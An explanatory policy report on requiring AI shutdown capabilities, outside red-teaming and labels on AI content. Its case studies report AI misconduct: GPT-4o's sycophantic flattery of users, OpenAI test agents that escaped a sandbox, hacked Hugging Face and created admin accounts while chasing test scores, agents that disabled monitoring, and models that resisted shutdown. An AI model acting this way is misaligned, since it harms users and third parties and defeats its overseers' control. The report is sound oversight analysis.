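# Requiring AI developers to have a shutdown capability, outside attack testing and labels on AI-generated content

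## What the three requirements ask of developers

Lawmakers have asked three things of AI developers, the companies that train AI models and usually run them for customers. Developers should be able to shut down a model that is already in use, let outsiders attack it to find out how its safeguards fail, and make its output recognisable as machine-made. The three demands have separate histories, and by December 2026 some were much closer to being law than others.

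An imagined company, Tallis, can illustrate the three requirements. Tallis trains a chatbot that generates text and pictures. Several million people use it through an app, and a few thousand businesses have built it into their products, including a hospital that books appointments with it and a newspaper that illustrates articles with its pictures. These businesses are deployers, meaning that they use an AI system someone else trained. EU law calls Tallis the provider. To meet the shutdown requirement, Tallis would have to build controls that halt the chatbot quickly and decide in advance who may use them, including outside working hours. To meet the testing requirement, it would have to give outside testers access so they could try to make the chatbot misbehave. The labelling requirement would mean marking every picture, and perhaps every paragraph, the chatbot produces.

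Testing comes first, before release, and is repeated while the product is in use. It suits harms that someone can discover by trying to cause them, such as a chatbot giving out weapon instructions when a user phrases the request cleverly. Shutdown limits how long a harm continues once something has gone wrong. Labels address deception once content reaches people who have never used Tallis. None of the three can replace the others. A label doesn't stop a chatbot that is breaking into a company's network, and switching off the chatbot doesn't remove a forged photograph that someone posted yesterday.

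### How a hosted model reaches its users

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called model weights. Tallis keeps copies of the file on servers in data centres. When a user types a question, the app sends it to one of those servers, which runs the model (a step called inference) and returns the answer. The hospital's software does the same through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Neither the user nor the hospital has a copy of the weights.

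If the chatbot works as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself, the exchange repeats many times. The model produces a command, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as its next input. Stopping inference breaks this loop and prevents the model from acting further, but does not undo what the agent has already done. A program that the agent started elsewhere may keep running.

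Since every request passes through machines that Tallis controls, the company can restrict the model without shutting it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the options into five groups: blocking particular users, capping how often the model answers, removing features or filtering outputs, forbidding particular uses, and withdrawing the model altogether. In one hypothetical case from the paper, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour, which makes agents built on its model practical for the first time. Journalists then find some of those agents running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except critical customers it had listed beforehand, such as emergency services, and spends months dealing with the culprits before raising the limit again. A developer can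 also stop short of a shutdown with a rollback, which replaces the model in use with an earlier version.

"Kill switch" is a slightly misleading name. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that a powerful system can't be shut down by unplugging one machine, because it runs across many computers at once. One commercial product, from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

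All of this depends on the developer keeping the weights to itself. If Tallis had published them, making its chatbot an open-weight model, anyone could run a copy on their own hardware, and nothing Tallis did to its servers would affect that copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The problem is milder when a business partner holds a copy of the weights, but O'Brien and colleagues still advise developers to handle those arrangements with care.

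### Having a switch and being told to use it

A shutdown capability is a developer's technical and organisational ability to stop or limit a model it runs. A shutdown order is a government's command to use that ability. A legislature can create one without the other, though public argument often treats them as the same thing. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, contains a separate provision for each. Developers would have to maintain the capability, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown.

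A developer can also receive an order that isn't based on a shutdown statute. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The government relied on export control law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged this a plausible legal basis, though the facts remained unclear.

A shutdown capability raises practical questions about what it costs and whether it works in time, while an order to use it raises questions about power. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Someone who distrusts the government's judgment could consistently want every developer to have the capability but oppose giving officials any say in its use.

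The shutdown capability is organisational as well as technical, because a switch that works in seconds is of little use unless someone at Tallis notices the trouble. Axios reports that OpenAI uses an AI system to read its agents' written reasoning and alert staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Responders must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This kind of detection is far from dependable. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight every time.

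A developer also has to be willing to use its shutdown capability. O'Brien and colleagues note that withdrawing a model can lose its developer money, damage its reputation and perhaps lead to a lawsuit, while a less careful competitor keeps selling. That is probably the best argument for making the capability compulsory, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the competitive disadvantage of preparing. The rule would do less to ensure that developers use the capability, because a company with an excellent one may still hesitate. Hesitation is sometimes right, because customers may depend on the model. The hospital's appointment desk stops when Tallis's chatbot does, so a serious shutdown plan includes a fallback for such customers.

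### Red-teaming, capability tests, audits and bounties

Red-teaming came to AI from cybersecurity, where a team of professionals acts as the attacker. A US executive order of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". At Tallis, red-teamers might spend three weeks trying to get forbidden answers out of the chatbot. The most serious flaw they could find is a universal jailbreak, a single method that makes the model answer nearly all the questions its safeguards should block. A successful attack proves that the safeguards have a hole. If no attack succeeds, there may still be one that other testers, or the same testers with more time or access, would find.

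A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can solve a set of hacking exercises, and it can be run on a model with no safeguards. A model with dangerous abilities may be well protected, and a weak model may be poorly protected, so neither a capability test nor an attack test can replace the other. The executive order made this distinction in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which covered models with dangerous abilities even when the developer had added safeguards against the use of those abilities.

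In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company does what a law or its own safety plan requires. The auditor reads records and interviews staff, but may never attack the model. A company could therefore pass by following a poor safety plan exactly.

A bug bounty is a standing offer of payment to anyone who finds and reports a flaw. Nobody appoints the finders or assigns them parts of the system to examine, so a bounty can run for a year without anyone looking at the worst weakness. But it draws on far more people than a company could hire, and it continues after release.

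IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explained in an article on red-teaming that the output of generative AI shifts with small changes in wording and context, which makes a fixed numerical standard hard to write. With red-teaming, a government can instead list the outcomes it fears most and have independent testers look for them. But even good testing before release misses things, and O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons. Some dangers appear only when a model meets other systems or determined criminals, a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, and users keep finding ways to make a released model more capable than it was during testing. This is the main reason to have a shutdown capability as well as tests.

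### Signed metadata, watermarks and visible labels

Suppose the newspaper publishes a Tallis picture of a flooded street. Readers may want to know its provenance, meaning where it came from and how it has been changed since. Tallis and the newspaper can help in three ways, which fail in different circumstances.

Signed metadata is a provenance record attached to the picture file. It might state that Tallis's model made the image on a certain day and that an editor cropped it later. A cryptographic signature makes any later tampering with the record detectable. C2PA is the main technical standard for signed metadata. The record can hold a lot of detail, but it isn't part of the picture itself, so software that copies only the picture leaves it out. A picture without metadata may therefore be a genuine photograph or a Tallis image whose metadata was lost.

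A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, such as faint changes to the pixels of an image or a statistical tilt in the choice of words in a text. A separate program, called a detector, can find it. Because the pattern is part of the content, it can survive copying that strips the metadata. But it holds less information than metadata, and detection is probabilistic, so a detector can miss a watermark or return a false positive, wrongly reporting a human's work as AI-made.

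A visible label is a notice that a person can read, such as a line under the picture stating that AI made it. Unlike metadata or a watermark, it reaches readers who have no special software. A platform can check uploaded files for metadata or a watermark and show a visible label when it finds one. Tallis is best placed to embed the hidden marks, but the newspaper or the platform controls what readers see, so a law that places a duty on Tallis alone may leave the newspaper's readers without a visible label.

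### From pledges to law

Outside attack testing and content labels entered US policy together on 21 July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (listed in Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The text, which OpenAI reproduced in *Moving AI governance forward*, has eight items. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for all major releases within its scope. In a separate item, they promised bounties or similar rewards because weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming". They also promised provenance records, watermarks or both for AI-generated sound and images. This promise did not cover written text, so Tallis would have had to mark its pictures but not its essays. None of the eight items concerned stopping a model already in use.

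The pledge also applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, a bar a smaller company might never reach. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a near-identical version from that September, instead compared each company's new models with that company's own best one. Enforcement was the larger gap. The commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023).

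The executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their red-team results to the government. Until officials set a better threshold, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. IAPP described this as a requirement to red-team, but the clause only required companies to report results and did not require them to use outside testers. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

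The pledges had also spread abroad. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China, accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. The companies repeated the promises on red-teaming and on marking AI-generated audio and images. Each also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below them. Twelve companies have published safety policies, some of them before the Seoul summit, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment plans among the features they share. The Seoul commitment covers the decision to develop or deploy a model, but does not require companies to have the means to withdraw a product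 that millions of people already use.

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) would have required developers of very expensive models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the models and derivatives they controlled, but the governor vetoed the bill.

By December 2026, labeling was the most firmly established in law of the three requirements. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires it, and China has required labels on synthetic content since September 2025. Attack testing is only partly mandatory. The EU Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but developers can use their own staff. Illinois has a law on outside audits, but these need not include attack testing. WUSF reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) that a US federal order in June 2026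 set up voluntary government review of new models before release, and that the order cannot be read as creating mandatory licensing. No US federal statute requires a shutdown capability. The AI Kill Switch Act had not passed by 26 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Rep. Ted Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress takes over in January. Developers in China must assess models before deployment and report incidents, but Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that preparation for emergencies was still underdeveloped.

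## Four systems that had to be stopped, 2012 to 2026

No US federal statute requires a shutdown capability, so most of the evidence on halts comes from companies that had to stop a system with whatever controls they happened to have. This section covers four well-documented cases, three involving AI models and the earliest involving stock-trading software. It includes the trading case because a regulator with legal powers investigated it and published its findings, whereas much of what the public knows about the AI cases comes from the companies themselves.

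### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, an order router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router began sending orders that no customer had asked for, and Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

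The fault dated back to 2003, when Knight stopped using one of the router's features but left the code on its servers. Two years later it moved the counter that had made the feature stop once an order was complete, and it never retested the feature. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old feature's on-off setting. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

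From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 automated e-mails that named the router and described the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server ran the old feature and kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. Senior staff noticed a large position building up at the opening but could not quickly tell where it came from, so the router kept trading while technicians looked for the cause.

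One attempted repair, removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, made the problem worse because those servers then began to malfunction like the eighth. By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight lost over $460 million. Averaged over 45 minutes, that is about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, and acting on the e-mails would have avoided it. The average gives a fair idea of the scale, but the losses can't have been so even, because the failed repair caused seven more servers to send bad orders and the total depended on the price at which Knight later sold the unwanted shares.

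No person could have reacted fast enough to prevent all of the unwanted trades. The account where the shares accumulated had a $2 million limit. Knight's holdings reached roughly $6.65 billion, counting shares bought and shares sold short together, and at an even pace they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. Staff had to remember the figure because the monitoring screen did not display it. The screen also raised no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Elsewhere in the firm, one trading group had automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

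The SEC also found that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, had no firm-wide cap that would block further orders, and gave technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The lack of guidance probably explains much of the 45 minutes. Disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause of the fault, while a repair or a rollback to earlier code required understanding the problem, which Knight's technicians did not.

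Knight was the main victim and ran short of the capital regulators require. Its trades also helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices that morning and some got better ones. The SEC described no harm from the halt itself.

Since 2011 the SEC's market access rule had already required brokers such as Knight to maintain controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders. Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the rule, but their review mostly consisted of listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. Nobody asked what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 a different system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed that system without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In March 2012 its chief executive certified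 that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, but did not certify that it complied.

Knight paid $12 million to settle, under 3% of what the fault had cost it, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. A legislature that copied the rule for AI developers might therefore get a lot of paperwork without a working switch. A rehearsal that fed the system a fault and timed the response would have been a better test than an inventory.

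### The GPT-4o rollback, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early use for two days and by Sunday knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

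Users noticed the problem too, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. A user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and got them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Nobody knows how many people were harmed, but ChatGPT had about 500 million active users, so even a rare effect could have reached many of them.

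Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against these results, released the update, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and people sometimes reward agreement. A trial that asked users whether they liked the result was therefore poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

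This was the easiest of the four halts. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, needed nobody's permission and still had the previous version. Users kept a working chatbot throughout. The rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults, a reasonable worry after Knight. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a post from Tuesday 29 April in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day.

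OpenAI used a quick partial fix while it worked on the slower, complete one. Better tools might have shortened the rollback by some hours, but the update had been spreading for about three days before anyone intervened. A law requiring a faster off switch would have done little to shorten that delay. OpenAI's own remedies were mostly meant to catch problems sooner. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let volunteers try some updates early, and block a launch over a behavioural problem even when it could not measure it.

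### The export controls of June 2026

In the third case, the developer stopped because of a government order. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Stratfor's *U.S.: Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees.

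So a restriction on some users became a shutdown for all of them, probably because Anthropic couldn't tell which users it covered. A developer may know a customer's e-mail address and payment details without knowing the person's citizenship. When a request arrives from another company's software, the developer usually can't see who typed it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls to establish their users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving Americans, but it would have had to check every user's nationality.

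The government had acted on reports of jailbreaks that could get round the models' safeguards. It did not publish the order at the time, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the Commerce Department's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence for specified exports or transfers.

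Both powers were designed for technology that is transferred, but Anthropic's customers never received the model weights. The main legal doubt was whether a law about transferring technology also covers using it remotely. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented and reported that developers and their customers were concerned about how readily the government would intervene again. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible, which suggests that a future administration could try the same approach without waiting for Congress to pass a shutdown statute.

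The Commerce Department first authorised release of the two models to specific trusted partners, Mayer Brown reported. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, rescinded the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company said it would restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Most customers were therefore without the models for about 19 days.

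Anthropic halted the models immediately after the order, and they returned with stronger protection. A 19-day halt was reasonable if the jailbreaks were as serious as officials feared, but outsiders could not check whether they were. The public knew how the order affected customers but very little about the danger it had averted. It is also unclear whether a complete stop was necessary while Anthropic worked on the safeguards, since a developer can instead restrict particular uses or accounts. Because Anthropic could stop the models so effectively, it mattered more that the decision to stop them was sound.

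### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. No one had told the agents to do this. OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking, and had deliberately switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, and the agents went looking for the answers elsewhere.

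Most of the dates come from two OpenAI documents published on 26 August 2026, a technical report on the incident and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Hugging Face, the victim, gives its account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
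| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service; OpenAI takes it offline, finds signs of a break-in and rebuilds it |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents get back onto the internet the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
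| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and then tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models involved |

The on-call staff who investigated the alert of 27 June had a chance to prevent the break-in. They correctly traced the activity to the test but let the test continue. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so suspicious activity could have looked like the test working. The alert that led to a halt came 22 days later. The leaders who handled the crash in early July did not realise how significant the agents' messages to one another were, although another team had noticed such messages in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before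 Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that it had caused one. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the break-in during the week of 13 July. But Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack, so it could not ask the model's developer to stop it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials and connected the attack to OpenAI. A victim in this position needs a way to trace an agent to its developer before the developer's shutdown capability can help.

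Containment then took ten days, from the alert on 19 July to 29 July. OpenAI blocked the hacking test completely on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work on the research models, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and inference on the model mainly responsible and on models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. A developer may have many versions of a model in use at once and has to know about each one to be able to stop it.

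Stopping the models did not undo their work, either. Early on 20 July, responders terminated six software containers and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. A day earlier, agents running on a different unreleased model had found material the first group left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. Switching off only the original model would have left that opening in place.

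The agents had run code on 41 of the production units that process datasets at Hugging Face. They had also seen limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public. OpenAI's customers did not lose data or service, but the halt disrupted the company's own model development. OpenAI paused a major form of training on its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

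OpenAI was already monitoring some of its agents' written reasoning, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the software with hindsight, including its ability to catch the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July. An alert also helps only if someone is convinced by it, and no one was convinced by the alert of 27 June.

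OpenAI announced remedies for what its responders had lacked. It began developing tools to halt tests across the organisation by type of task or agent, and clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may restart it. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the people alerted do not respond quickly.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored clear signs that agents had escaped, and deceived the public about its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide details. Bonta is suing under the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance, an old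 legal doctrine covering conduct that endangers the community. He wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of money people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. He also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. The court has not ruled on the claims. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes the lack of monitoring central to the case, so the suit may help settle whether existing law already requires developers to monitor their internal tests. Shutdown bills also followed the July incident. A bill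 that covered only products on sale would not have applied to that incident, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype OpenAI never meant to release.

### What each halt needed

In all four cases, stopping the system depended on someone noticing the fault, someone having the authority to act, a technical way to stop it, and a fallback for users who relied on it.

| Case | Detection | Authority | Technical means | Fallback |
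|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Alarms that staff would read, and limits that trip automatically | A rule allowing technicians to disconnect without a diagnosis | A cut-off between the router and the exchanges | Another route for customers' orders |
| GPT-4o | A test for sycophancy, and more weight on testers' doubts | OpenAI's own decision | A change of instructions, then a rollback | The previous version |
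| Export controls | Evidence of how serious the jailbreaks were | A lawful order with a clear scope | A way to restrict some users and keep serving others | An older model or another supplier |
| Hugging Face | Monitoring of internal tests, and staff who connect the signals | A named person who can stop a test | A tool that finds and stops every running version | A model that Hugging Face could use for its investigation |

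Shutting the system down was seldom the slowest step. Anthropic stopped two widely used models on the day of the order, and OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in about a day. The delays of 45 minutes at Knight and three weeks at OpenAI after the June alert occurred largely because the people who saw the signs did not understand them or had no rule requiring them to stop first and investigate later. A law that requires only a shutdown capability would not address this most common cause of delay. It could also require developers to set conditions for stopping in advance and to name the people who may act on them.

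Dependence on the model, by contrast, is a reason to hesitate before stopping it, since the more customers rely on a model, the more harm a false alarm does. Users of GPT-4o barely noticed the halt because an acceptable replacement was ready. Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a harder time. The order named only those two models, so customers could presumably turn to Anthropic's older ones, but a business that had built a product around the newest model's abilities might find that the product no longer worked. In the Tallis case, the hospital could prepare by testing its booking software on a second model every few months and keeping enough staff to answer the telephone.

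Hugging Face discovered a related form of dependence during its emergency. To reconstruct the attack, it had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and it first tried commercial models hosted by their developers. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a company studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It now advises other companies to have such a model ready in advance. This would also protect a customer against a shutdown order. But a developer cannot shut down a model that runs on a customer's own machines, so if many customers take this advice, a developer's shutdown capability will cover less of the AI in use.

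These four cases cannot show how often halts fail, because they became public only when something went badly wrong or a government intervened. A developer that quietly stops a faulty model within ten minutes has little reason to announce it. The cases also cannot show that a statutory duty would have shortened any of the delays in the AI cases. Of the three companies that had to stop a system, only Knight was under a specific duty to have such controls, and it failed anyway, though perhaps the same rule helped other brokers avoid similar disasters. None of the cases involved an emergency in which the halt itself would have harmed hospitals or power grids.

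These cases also provide little evidence about a model that works against being stopped. OpenAI traced the July break-in mainly to agents trying to score well on a test, which they could do without aiming to stay switched on. In experiments, however, some models have interfered with instructions to shut them down. OpenAI also reported in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as Boone noted in covering the lawsuit. A developer would therefore be wise to keep its alarms and shutdown controls on systems that the agents cannot alter, and to test that separation by attacking it.

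## The AI Kill Switch Act and California's shutdown plan

Eight months before OpenAI had to roll back GPT-4o, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, usually known as SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to have the capability for a prompt "full shutdown" of a model before they began training it. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

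The final text defined a full shutdown as halting the training of such a model, and halting the finished model and any derivatives of it if the developer controlled them. Developers also had to write down in advance when they would use the capability, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure such as the power grid.

The bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 defined a full shutdown as covering a model and all its copies and derivatives. Developers of open-weight models objected that they could never comply, because they cannot reach copies on other people's machines. Under that definition, Tallis could not lawfully train a model that it meant to publish. Wiener answered the objection with an amendment that limited the shutdown requirement to what a developer controls. As a result, the bill would do nothing about a dangerous model whose weights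 were already public.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to the bill's focus on the largest models, since smaller and more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He did not criticise the shutdown clause. The experts he then convened avoided the idea of a kill switch. The law that followed in 2025, SB 53, relies on transparency, and the California Assembly's analysis described it as "much narrower than its predecessor".

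### What H.R. 9917 would require

Congress took up the idea after the break-in at Hugging Face. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, on 23 July 2026. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported, though House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. The sponsor's draft of 13 July (U.S. Congress, 2026) would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. It leaves many details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, which would have 90 days to write the first rules and would revise them every year.

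The bill applies to a company that operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, at US cloud prices. It covers the company only if it also offers the system to others through an API or hosted service and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The definition also covers companies that operate products built on such a model, so a large deployer could have to maintain its own switch in addition to the developer's.

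The revenue test leaves out a well-funded laboratory that has just released its first product, however capable the model, because the laboratory has no revenue from the year before. It may also leave out an established company's new models. If "such technology" means a particular model, one released in June would have earned nothing in the previous year, so the newest and least understood systems would be exempt until at least the January after their release. CISA could close these gaps because it can redefine both the companies and the technology the law covers.

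Every company within the definition would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The draft does not explain how shutting down differs from stopping inference. It also omits training, which SB 1047 included and which OpenAI partly paused in July. More seriously, it sets no time limit, requires no rehearsal and does not require anyone to be on duty to use the switch. CISA could add all of these by rule. But a company that corrects a "technical defect" within 30 days of discovering it commits no violation, and a switch that turns out not to work might well count as one.

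CISA must also consider requiring a graduated set of measures, which the bill calls a "deployment-corrections framework", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. The measures start with slowing the model's answers or reducing its computing power, then move to disabling one of its abilities, suspending it and finally shutting it down. They also include moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Suppose Tallis discovers that agents built on its chatbot are issuing refunds that nobody requested. It could disable payments for every agent and leave the hospital's appointment desk running, whereas a full shutdown would stop both.

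### When the government could step in

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of the four actions on finding that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds of incident, and none counts if it happens during red-teaming "or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
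- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from monitoring or shutdown controls;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. After receiving an order, it would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model weights and activity records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. CISA would then check that it had, by inspection if necessary, and the Secretary would send Congress a report explaining the decision. The draft sets no deadline for that report and no end date for the order.

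### What refusing an order would cost

Suppose the Secretary orders Tallis to shut down its chatbot at noon on a Monday and Tallis refuses. Tallis has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider. If it files at noon on Wednesday, the Secretary has five days to decide, until noon the following Monday. If the Secretary doesn't respond by then, the petition is considered denied. The order stays in force throughout, and the maximum penalty for defying it is $20 million a day, so Tallis could owe up to $140 million by the end of the seventh day.

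This is a small sum for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $185 million a day, so seven days of maximum fines would equal about 18 hours of revenue. For a company that only just meets the bill's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, a single day's maximum fine would equal about 15 days of revenue.

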